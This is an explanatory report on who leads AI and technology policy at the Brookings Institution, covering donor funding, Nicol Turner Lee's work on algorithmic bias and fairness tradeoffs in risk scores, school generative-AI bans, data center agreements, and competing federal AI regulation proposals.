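# AI and technology policy at the Brookings Institution: its leaders and their positions

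## Who leads AI and technology policy work at Brookings

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., whose scholars study public policy and write recommendations for policymakers. It dates from 1916, according to Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*. Two groups lead its work on AI: the Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) and the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (the AIET Initiative). CTI covers technology policy in general, and the sociologist Nicol Turner Lee has directed it since July 2020. The engineer Elham Tabassi has led the AIET Initiative since March 2025.

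Brookings divides its research among five programs: Governance Studies, Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, and Brookings Metro, which works on cities and regions. The programs contain centers, including CTI in Governance Studies. Brookings (2025) called the AIET Initiative "institution-wide" when it announced Tabassi's appointment. Its task is to connect AI research across programs. Brookings lists seven centers that the initiative links, including CTI and centers on China, on education, and on regulation and markets. Brookings' description does not put CTI or its fellows under Tabassi.

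### The Center for Technology Innovation

When Brookings (2010) announced CTI on June 25 of that year, the planned topics included broadband, privacy, cybersecurity, social networking, health information technology and virtual education, but not AI. The founding director was Darrell West, according to his biography at Cato Unbound, an online magazine. West, a political scientist, had left Brown University after 26 years to become vice president and director of Governance Studies at Brookings (The Brown Daily Herald, 2008), a job he began in July 2008. CTI was part of Governance Studies, so for its first decade its director was also the vice president in charge of the whole program.

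Turner Lee took over the center on July 1, 2020. West announced the change in Brookings' *Nicol Turner Lee named as new director*, and wrote that he would stay on as a senior fellow in CTI and as vice president. He must have stepped down as vice president between July 2020 and May 2024, because by then Camille Busette was interim head of Governance Studies, according to Brookings' *Leadership* page. Brookings advertised for a permanent head that year, and Busette got the job and held the full title in June 2026. West remains a senior fellow in CTI and holds the Douglas Dillon Chair in Governmental Studies. His books include *Turning Point* (2020), on policymaking and AI, which he wrote with John R. Allen, then president of Brookings.

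Before Turner Lee came to Brookings as a fellow in 2016, she worked on who has access to communications networks. At the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, another think tank, she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, later cited the study in its National Broadband Plan. She was also chief research and policy officer of the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council. Her book *Digitally Invisible* (2024) is also about who has access to these networks. Brookings' *Nicol Turner Lee* profile describes the subject of her research as technology and social justice.

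CTI also publishes *TechTank*, a blog with a companion podcast. Turner Lee and West are its co-editors-in-chief. People outside the center can also contribute. In October 2026, for example, Tabassi and four co-authors wrote a post for the blog on how countries evaluate AI models.

### The AIET Initiative

Brookings set up the AIET Initiative in 2018, and its early leadership is poorly documented. Chris Meserole, a fellow in the Foreign Policy program, was its deputy director, according to *Dr. Chris Meserole*, a biography published by CNAS, another Washington think tank. He was also its director, presumably later. Brookings' *Chris Meserole* page confirms the directorship and lists him as a former expert, but gives no dates for either. The sources found do not show who directed the initiative before him or between his departure and Tabassi's arrival.

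Brookings announced Tabassi's appointment on January 30, 2025, and she started on March 10. She is an electrical engineer with more than 25 years in the civil service, and she came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. There she invented an algorithm, now a global standard, for judging the quality of fingerprint images. She later led the creation of NIST's AI Innovation Lab, became the agency's chief AI advisor and was lead author on its AI Risk Management Framework. She was also the first federal AI standards coordinator.

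She is a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development at Brookings, a different program from Turner Lee's. She was still the initiative's director in April 2026, when she opened an event on Stanford University's AI Index (Brookings, *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy*, 2026).

### Wheeler, Kerry and MacCarthy

Three other people at Brookings write regularly on AI regulation, but none runs a center or is a regular full-time scholar there. Strobe Talbott, then president of Brookings, explained in *New York Times Allegations and Response* (2016) that "senior fellow" is a title for full-time scholars, while nonresident fellows are outside experts from universities, companies and other think tanks.

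Tom Wheeler is a visiting fellow in Governance Studies. As chairman of the FCC from 2013 to 2017, he led the adoption of net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) and of privacy protections for consumers. Before that, he represented industries the FCC regulates, as president of the cable trade association NCTA and the wireless trade association CTIA. He also started or helped start several communications companies. Brookings' *Tom Wheeler* profile lists a fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School, consulting for Gerson Lehrman Group and Third Bridge, and a seat on the advisory board of the company RapidSOS. His title does not mention CTI, but Brookings features his articles on the center's page, most recently one dated November 2, 2026.

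Cameron Kerry has been at Brookings since December 2013, as the first Ann R. and Andrew H. Tisch Distinguished Visiting Fellow, in Governance Studies and CTI. A lawyer, he was general counsel and then acting secretary of the Commerce Department, which includes Tabassi's old agency, NIST, under President Obama. In government he led work on a White House blueprint for consumer privacy and drafted legislation to go with it. According to Brookings' *Cameron F. Kerry* profile, he leads two projects, one on the privacy debate in Congress and one, the Forum for Cooperation on AI, that brings together officials and experts from several countries. He often publishes with Tabassi. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, which they wrote with Brooke Tanner and others in August 2026, discusses that summer's international meetings on AI.

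Mark MacCarthy is a nonresident senior fellow in CTI. He is based mainly at Georgetown University, as an adjunct professor in the graduate program in communication, culture and technology and in the philosophy department, and a nonresident senior fellow at the law school's Institute for Technology Law and Policy. He has a doctorate in philosophy and a master's degree in economics. He first worked in government as a regulatory analyst at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and a staff member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He then moved to business, where he ran the Washington office of Capital Cities/ABC, was a senior vice president at Visa and headed public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. He also wrote the book *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023), according to his Brookings profile.

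| Name | Post in 2026 | Dates Brookings gives |
|---|---|---|
| Nicol Turner Lee | Senior fellow, Governance Studies; director, CTI | Fellow from 2016; director since July 1, 2020 |
| Darrell West | Senior fellow, CTI; Douglas Dillon Chair in Governmental Studies | CTI director until Turner Lee took over in 2020 |
| Elham Tabassi | Senior fellow, Global Economy and Development; director, AIET Initiative | Since March 10, 2025 |
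| Tom Wheeler | Visiting fellow, Governance Studies | None for this post |
| Cameron Kerry | Tisch Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Governance Studies and CTI | Since December 2013 |
| Mark MacCarthy | Nonresident senior fellow, CTI | None for this post |

### What directors decide and what fellows decide

Brookings takes no positions as an institution, so its center directors do not set policy positions for their centers. Everything it publishes represents "the sole conclusions of its authors", and scholars keep final authority over method, analysis, conclusions and presentation. Talbott added in 2016 that they also choose which issues to study. If Wheeler and West disagree about a bill, neither Turner Lee nor Busette has to resolve it.

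Brookings' summary of these policies covers the board, the president and the executives who oversee the programs, but not center directors, so the best guide to directors' powers is probably what they have done. They start projects, as Turner Lee did in 2023 with the AI Equity Lab, which works on nondiscriminatory AI. They also host events and represent their center's work in public, and Turner Lee helps edit her center's blog. Tabassi's remit looks broader but thinner. The AIET Initiative does its own research, links Brookings' centers, and convenes people from industry, government and universities. Brookings also plans an "AI capability hub" to give its scholars AI tools and technical staff. All of this can influence which questions get attention, but it doesn't let a director veto a fellow's conclusions.

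Fellows may not lobby or promote a donor's interests. Talbott wrote that they also may not endorse specific legislation in meetings with government officials. They can still argue for or against a bill in print, under their own names.

### Money from technology companies

More than 80 percent of Brookings' revenue came from gifts and grants as of 2023, according to its *Donor FAQs* (2023), and some of the donors are companies whose products its scholars want regulated. From July 2024 to June 2025, Amazon gave $500,000 to $999,999, Meta gave $250,000 to $499,999, and Microsoft gave $100,000 to $249,999, according to Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, and since Brookings does not let corporations give anonymously, they probably gave nothing that year. In the second half of 2025, Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $500,000 to $999,999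 (Brookings, 2026).

Brookings' finances were roughly $90 million to $100 million in 2023, according to Ballotpedia. If they stayed near that level, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together supplied about 1 to 2 percent of the total in 2024–25. That amount could still matter a good deal to a single center, but the donor lists do not break gifts down by program.

Some smaller gifts came from donors connected to these people. NCTA, which Wheeler once ran, gave between $25,000 and $49,999. The foundation of Andrew and Ann Tisch, for whom Kerry's fellowship is named, gave between $100,000 and $249,999.

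Authors disclose such ties in their articles. At the end of *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, described Google, Amazon and Meta as "general, unrestricted donors", meaning that their money is not for any particular project. In the same article, they accused the three companies of fighting regulation so that they could make their own rules. This is decent evidence that a Brookings author can attack a donor in print, but much weaker evidence about subtler effects, such as which projects get funded.

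The most detailed criticism of corporate money at Brookings came in August 2016, when Eric Lipton and Brooke Williams published two articles in the *New York Times*. They mainly criticized the Metropolitan Policy Program, now Brookings Metro, rather than CTI. Drawing on thousands of pages of internal documents, they reported that Brookings had promised "donation benefits" to donors including Microsoft and the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, such as events that brought executives together with government officials. They also wrote that think tanks had shown drafts to donors, whose opinions helped shape the final reports.

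Talbott called the overall picture "tendentious". He replied that scholars always had the final say, and that Brookings neither lobbied for donors nor requested meetings with officials on their behalf. He acknowledged that Brookings had reviewed a draft of Hitachi's paper on "smart cities", but pointed out that Brookings scholars had published criticism of the technology-first approach to cities. On Microsoft, he cited Brookings' outside auditors, who had examined the relationship and were satisfied with how Brookings had filled in its tax return. The auditors' conclusion about the tax return does little to settle the question of influence.

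He also conceded that a 2014 memorandum with the home builder Lennar contained "inappropriate" language, because it gave the impression that scholars would publicly validate a Lennar project in return for funding. Brookings had tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in 2015, before the reporters showed it the documents, and had added rules for nonresident scholars, the category MacCarthy now belongs to. Still, the concession is hard to reconcile with the Brookings statement, printed in Fortune (2016), that the line between research and lobbying there is "always clear, hard, and recognized".

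A later complaint involved CTI more directly. In January 2019, Yoichi Funabashi wrote in *The Think-Tank Dilemma* that Brookings was under scrutiny for six-figure donations from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. A Huawei press release quoted West, then a vice president of Brookings, on the findings of a report about public safety technology in cities. Huawei evidently thought the report was good publicity, though that does not establish that it paid for the work. No Brookings reply to the criticism has turned up. Under Brookings's current donor guidelines, any funding from outside the United States goes through a review. The review considers the funder's "democratic status" and its record of support for independent research, a test that seems to have been written more for governments than for companies.

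## Algorithmic bias and unequal access to AI

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system produces systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. Turner Lee's most detailed work on it is *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* (Brookings, 2019), written with Paul Resnick, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton of the Better Business Bureau. They argued that bias can arise without any intent to discriminate, that companies should look for it before releasing a system, and that Congress should clarify how civil rights law applies to such bias. In later work, Turner Lee has linked bias to unequal internet access, pointing out that many of the people who get worse results from algorithms also lack the access they would need to benefit from AI.

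Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton counted worse results for a group as bias only where "there is no relevant difference between groups that justifies such harms". Under this definition, a lender that refuses one group more often is biased if both groups repay equally well, but may not be if they don't. People who agree on the facts about a system can still disagree about whether a difference between groups justifies the harm, and therefore about whether the system is biased.

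One of the two causes the paper concentrates on is past human prejudice that survives in the data. Amazon trained a recruiting tool, which it later dropped, on ten years of resumes, mostly from white men, and the tool marked down any resume containing the word "women's". Princeton researchers ran standard software over 2.2 million words and found that it associated European names with pleasantness more than it did African-American names. Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney found that searches for African-American names brought up more ads for arrest records. Ads can also create a feedback loop. Someone who clicks on an offer of high-interest credit gets more such offers, and may never see the cheaper loan they qualify for.

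The other cause is data that represent some groups badly. Joy Buolamwini of MIT tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They were wrong 1 percent of the time for white men, but for darker-skinned women one system was wrong more than 20 percent of the time and the other two 34 percent. Too much data about a group can also harm it. Black Americans are over-represented in mug-shot databases, which gives police software more chances to match them falsely.

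The three authors explained why hiding race and sex from an algorithm often fails to prevent bias. Other facts can stand in for the missing ones. Amazon chose neighborhoods for same-day delivery by their number of Prime members, their distance from a warehouse and the availability of drivers, and ended up excluding poor, mostly Black areas. Hiding sex can even create bias. Women reoffend less often than men in many places, so a risk score that ignores sex will overstate the risk that female defendants there will reoffend.

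### The bias impact statement

Their main proposal for companies is the bias impact statement, a set of questions that an algorithm's makers answer before and during its use to find and reduce bias. A company first checks the planned system against nondiscrimination law. It then asks whom the system could harm and how badly, with special caution about housing, jobs, credit, criminal justice and health care. If the risk is serious, a team from several departments works through the questions.

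The team first asks what the system will decide, whom it will affect most, whether the training data are diverse and reliable, and which groups the system might harm. It states how it will test for bias and what threshold will trigger a correction. It then considers incentives, including what the company stands to gain, how the company would notice a bad outcome and what it would do about one. The team also asks about feedback from users and civil society groups, and whether its own members are representative enough to foresee problems in other cultural settings. After release, the company keeps monitoring high-stakes systems and audits them regularly.

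All of this is voluntary, as is the paper's other advice to companies, such as hiring diverse design teams and keeping people involved in monitoring. New York University's AI Now Institute had already proposed an assessment for government agencies, with public notice, a comment period and a way to challenge decisions. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton thought this process might lack forethought and oversight. Still, a company would find it harder to fudge a public assessment than a private one.

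The recommendations for government are mostly for Congress. It should clarify how laws such as the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 apply online, a question that the civil rights provisions of later privacy bills also addressed. It should also create "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out systems under lighter rules and active supervision, and consider "safe harbors" for companies that collect sensitive data in order to find bias. A company can't tell whether its system treats Black applicants worse unless it knows which applicants are Black, and privacy law may stop it from asking. Another recommendation is for public agencies to teach people how algorithms affect them.

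Their example of a useful audit was one of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers found in 2017 that the tool's error rates differed by race, and the county put a rebuilt version into use in November 2018. Yet Turner Lee used the same county's tool as an example of harm in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), delivered to a House subcommittee. It had flagged Black families disproportionately for neglect investigations, and social workers had disagreed with its ratings a third of the time. She gave no dates for those findings, so they may describe the version that the county replaced, but if they describe the rebuilt one, the audit didn't solve the problem.

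### A hard case: risk scores for criminal defendants

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges use it in bail decisions. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarizes ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of the people who got one went on to reoffend.

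The following figures are illustrative, not data from COMPAS. They describe a score that works equally well for two groups by two reasonable standards but not by a third.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Total flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 75% | 75% |
| People wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

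Among people who will not reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in Group B. Equalizing the two rates would make flags less reliable in Group B or miss more reoffenders in Group A. If the score wrongly flagged 20 percent of Group B's non-reoffenders as well, it would wrongly flag 16 people instead of 4, and only 12 of the group's 28 flags (43 percent) would be right. Lowering Group A's rate to 5 percent, with 75 percent of its flags still right, would mean catching only 15 percent of its reoffenders instead of 60 percent.

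Chouldechova showed that this follows from a simple equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags, p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The FPR is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 20 percent, for Group A and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 5 percent, for Group B. If p differs between groups while PPV and FNR are the same, FPR must also differ.

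The COMPAS data cover 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. With those rates, and with equal positive predictive values and false negative rates for both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the white rate. Much of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear in any score that met Northpointe's standard.

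Other measures of fairness conflict in the same way. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan considered three conditions: that a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders get the same average score in each group, and that the same is true of non-reoffenders. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

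Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton cited this theorem, and Kleinberg took part in the roundtables behind their paper. They accepted that no system can, in general, equalize every kind of error. They wrote that "some principles need to be established" for which errors to equalize in which situations, but did not supply them. They advised looking first for ways to narrow gaps without making the system worse overall, and leaving the final decision to a person. That seems sensible, but the paper gives little help to a county that is choosing a risk score and has to decide which error matters more.

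A tool like COMPAS can partly avoid this conflict by producing both a numerical score and a recommendation. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes how to keep the scores equally meaningful for everyone while setting the recommendations so that error rates match. However, a "high risk" recommendation would then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group, like the 75 and 43 percent in the illustration.

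*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) showed that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair, although approximate fairness remains possible. A bias impact statement is a checklist of questions rather than formal criteria, so the theorem doesn't refute it. But a company that meets its own threshold for bias hasn't proved that its system is fair.

Critics of fairness requirements say that these requirements lead to deaths. In a study of COMPAS, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that satisfying common definitions of fairness could mean releasing more high-risk defendants, while the best policy for public safety placed a heavier burden on defendants of color. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton reported this finding and added that the extra crime might also affect Black and white neighborhoods unequally. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false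 positive rates as a measure of fairness. It notes that reoffending rates differ far more between men and women than between races, so anyone who demands equal false positive rates by race must also decide whether to demand them by sex.

Turner Lee and her co-authors replied that fairness and accuracy sometimes improve together, as when a company adds darker-skinned faces to its training data. For risk scores, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) is the best available reply. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared people in the COMPAS data who were alike in other recorded respects and found that Black people got risk scores 12 to 19 percent higher. They also found that common models made the bias in the data worse. Their main argument is that accuracy is measured against rearrests, because the data don't record who commits crimes. If police arrest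 Black people more readily, a fairer score can be worse at predicting arrests but no worse at predicting crime.

This argument answers the claim that making a score fairer must reduce safety. It is less convincing as evidence that a fairer score does not reduce safety, because without a reliable record of who commits crimes, it is hard to show whether the original or the adjusted score predicts crime better.

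### From biased results to unequal access

Turner Lee presented the AI Equity Lab in October 2023, at an event with Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. WorkRise's notice for the event (2023) described the lab's aim as "antiracist and nondiscriminatory AI". The lab's Brookings page lists workshops on eight areas, from criminal justice to voting rights, along with a research platform and a directory of experts from under-represented groups. More than 60 experts have taken part, according to Brookings' *Why an equity lens is critical*. It is hard to tell how much their discussions have changed the systems that companies sell.

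The 2019 paper is mostly about risks that careful companies can manage. Her tone was sharper in Brookings' *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024), where she called facial recognition and similar models "inherently biased" and described them as a layer on top of older systems of oppression. Her example was Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman whom Detroit police arrested in February 2023 for robbery and carjacking after facial recognition software matched her to an old photograph. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect. She was one of six Black people in the United States known at the time to have been falsely arrested because of the technology.

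In the same article Turner Lee compared having AI without full internet access to having the right to vote without the identification needed to use it. Her book *Digitally Invisible* (2024) is about people who lack that access. Between 2018 and 2020 she visited seven cities and small towns. In *The realities of being digitally invisible in the 21st century* (2024), she recounted how a man in Staunton, Virginia, missed out on temporary work because of his phone's data cap. A school principal in Marion, Alabama, gave her students more than 700 tablets, which became nearly useless in the pandemic because the students had no broadband at home. A fourth-generation farmer couldn't compete with high-tech farms because his good connection stopped at the edge of his property.

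She links bias and access mainly through their causes. In her account, discriminatory policing fills criminal databases with Black and Hispanic faces, and discriminatory investment leaves Black neighborhoods with slow internet. The software and the internet provider can both cause harm without anyone intending it. Amazon's same-day delivery map shows both bias and unequal access, since a rule that looked neutral cut Black neighborhoods off from a service. Unequal access may also contribute to bias directly, because much of the data behind current models comes from the public internet, and people who are rarely online contribute little to it. But the two problems don't always occur together. White farmers are among her "digitally invisible", and better broadband would not have kept Porcha Woodruff from being mistaken for someone else.

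### Civil rights law and "woke AI"

In September 2025 Turner Lee defended the laws on housing, credit and employment, which she had wanted to extend in 2019. She told the House subcommittee that these laws already forbid discrimination by AI but need agencies able to enforce them. As an example, she cited a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company that the attorney general of Massachusetts had announced that summer. The company had allegedly failed to reduce the risk that its automated lending model would harm Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students. She warned that recent cuts had weakened the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had said in 2023 that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for breaking credit law.

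President Trump had been moving federal policy in the opposite direction. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that hurt a protected group more than others, even unintentionally. In July he signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI. His AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for removing references to DEI from the NIST risk framework, whose lead author was Tabassi. In December he objected that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects.

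This last objection deserves an answer, because if two groups really do differ, a rule against unequal results could reward a company for making its system less accurate. Turner Lee did not directly address the "woke AI" order in her testimony. She responded to the administration by arguing that consumer protection helps AI spread, since the Action Plan itself lists distrust as an obstacle to adoption.

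Her earlier work contains a better reply. The 2019 definition excludes unequal results that a relevant difference justifies, so it doesn't demand equal results everywhere. Many of her cases are also plain factual errors, such as a program matching the wrong woman to a photograph, and fixing those doesn't make a program less truthful. The president's objection is stronger against changes to risk scores, where the measured rates do differ and people dispute what the measurements mean. Words like "antiracist" probably don't help her persuade officials who already suspect that work on bias is political.

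### Generative AI in schools

Turner Lee usually argues for more access to technology, but she wants to restrict generative AI in schools. In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) called for an immediate ban on students' use of generative AI for essays, homework, studying and coding projects. The ban would last until research shows how the tools affect learning and schools have adequate safeguards for children. It would exempt only classes in which students learn about AI itself. Sorelle Friedler is a computer scientist at Haverford College and a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings.

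Their main argument is that students learn to think by doing the work. Friedler had seen students pass introductory programming with AI help and then stare at blank screens in a later course because the tools could not do the harder assignments. Coding tools can now do far more, which makes it even easier to pass a course without learning much.

AI companies say that equity means giving working-class students AI tools. Friedler and Turner Lee answered that poorer students also deserve equal protection from misuse of the technology, and pointed out that schools for wealthy families in Silicon Valley restricted cellphones long before other schools did. This argument makes the ban easier to reconcile with Turner Lee's work on broadband, because she wants every student to have a connection but doesn't think every use of it is good for them. A school ban doesn't affect AI use at home, where richer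 families can pay for better tools and more supervision, a risk that Friedler and Turner Lee didn't address.

In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor quoted in *Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Klein, 2026), thinks switching off AI for whole schools is very difficult and maybe impossible, because so many digital tools now include it. Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* objects that no important new evidence about AI and learning had appeared in the six months before New York acted. Friedler and Turner Lee had anticipated a complaint like this. They admitted that nobody knew whether some uses help, but argued that schools should not experiment on students in the meantime. Their argument for caution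 is reasonable, but it supports a pause on untested tools better than a ban on nearly everything. Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) takes the milder position that schools should slow down but can still use vetted tools.

### Data centers

In Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026), Turner Lee and West also recommended that companies building data centers for AI sign legally binding contracts with the communities that host them. The contracts would cover jobs, tax revenue, electricity costs, and limits on water use and noise. A company would pay an exit fee if it closed a center early, and the public could track its promises on an online dashboard. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, for example, negotiated a limit of 20,000 gallons of water a day.

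In their report, Turner Lee and West also wrote that up to 22 percent of Americans lack broadband at home and may miss the benefits of AI in health care, education and work. They proposed that developers pay into a community fund that could expand internet service, and cited a data center project in Huntsville, Alabama, that led to better connections for rural residents. The report is friendlier to the industry than Turner Lee's article on schools. It treats local opposition partly as a threat to the growth of AI, and its examples include deals with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It discloses that all four companies are Brookings donors.

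Critics doubt that communities gain overall. Greg LeRoy, who directs the watchdog group Good Jobs First, gave his view in the title of *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (2026). FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes how hard it was to find signed agreements and warns that tax breaks could outweigh the financial benefits. Some of the deals Turner Lee and West presented as examples support that worry. El Paso, Texas, gave Meta an 80 percent cut in property taxes for 35 years, and Meta planned to employ 100 people at the site once it was running. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a 70 percent exemption for 20 years required at least 31 full-time jobs.

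The two authors would answer part of this criticism by banning secrecy clauses, publishing revenue forecasts net of tax breaks and tying the breaks to jobs. They also warned that a long tax break could outlast the data center itself, a warning that seems to apply to El Paso. But how good a contract is for a town depends on the town's bargaining power, and a poor town competing for investment may not have much. WRI's *Powering Progress*, which draws partly on Brookings research, therefore recommends such agreements to complement, not replace, state and local rules on data centers.

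## Federal AI legislation and who should enforce it

Congress has passed neither a general law on AI nor one on consumer privacy, and people at Brookings disagree about which kind of law it should pass. Wheeler wants a new agency, Kerry wants a privacy law, and MacCarthy wants licenses for the most capable models. West predicts that public anger will force a return to regulation. A dispute over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, underlies all four arguments.

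### What Washington has done since 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. President Trump then pursued the same goal through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. He also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, federal funding and the agencies'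 existing powers.

In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development at all. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. AI services likely to attract minors would have to check users' ages and include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework also asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, whereas Wheeler wants one.

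On June 2 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach, but participation is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

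Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Those that didn't could face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

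Part of the draft became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It is now the main AI bill in Congress. Its requirements depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills, apparently including this one, had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

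### Wheeler: a new agency and a duty of care

Wheeler wanted a new regulator before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 he and two other former Democratic officials, Gene Kimmelman and Phil Verveer, proposed a Digital Platform Agency to regulate the big technology companies, according to Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020). He extended the idea to AI in two articles of 2023, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* and Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. His argument is roughly this:

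- Premise 1: Companies that write their own rules write them for their own benefit, as online platforms did.
- Premise 2: Existing agencies each cover one sector and rely on laws written for an industrial economy. The main statute of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, dates from 1914.
- Premise 3: AI changes too fast for detailed rules.
- Conclusion: Congress should create an expert agency that supervises the writing of flexible standards and enforces them.

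The standards would build on the duty of care, the common-law obligation of a provider to anticipate and reduce the harm its product may do. Courts usually apply that duty after someone has been hurt, but Wheeler's agency would spell out in advance what the duty requires. The agency would choose a problem, set a deadline, and publish a report, which he compared to a prosecutor's brief, on the harm and possible remedies. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct. The agency could approve or edit each line, and would enforce the result. An advisory group would watch how the code worked and look for new problems.

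He pointed out that the government already does something similar in finance and electricity. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates parts of the financial markets through a code that the industry develops and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. A federal energy regulator oversees an industry-led body that writes rules to prevent blackouts. Wheeler and Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, used the same examples in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). They argued that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant and that nobody can enforce it.

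The best objection is that the industry would capture the process, because companies would help draft the rules and know more about their models than anyone else involved. Wheeler answers that the agency would define the problem first and have the final say, and that other groups would also take part in the drafting. He and Levin also worried that cooperation on safety could hide an anticompetitive alliance. They proposed that antitrust officials tell companies they may cooperate on safety as long as they don't share prices or business plans, much as the FTC and the Justice Department did for cyberthreats in 2014. These safeguards address price-fixing better than capture, because an agency that relies on the companies' expertise may not know which of the drafted rules to change.

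Wheeler saw a similar danger in licenses, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the Senate in May 2023. He compared a license to a moat around a castle, arguing that it adds costs for new competitors and moves competition to a government office, where big companies have political influence. He still thought some form of licensing might have a role.

Others object that a new agency would duplicate existing ones. SCSP, a think tank that works on technology and national security, argues that current regulators know their sectors and need more AI staff and better tools. Wheeler agrees that these regulators can deal with old abuses such as scams and job discrimination, but he thinks their separate decisions don't amount to a national policy. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues' podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), he said they lack the right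 culture, structure and personnel. Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) reports that Levin was still calling for another agency in February 2026. But a new agency would have to compete for the same scarce experts.

Wheeler's model for a standard that keeps up with technology is the mobile phone standard, which has gone from 1G to 5G. But those generations arrived about ten years apart, which would be far too slow for AI. His proposed agency would set deadlines for each code, but he didn't suggest how much time to allow.

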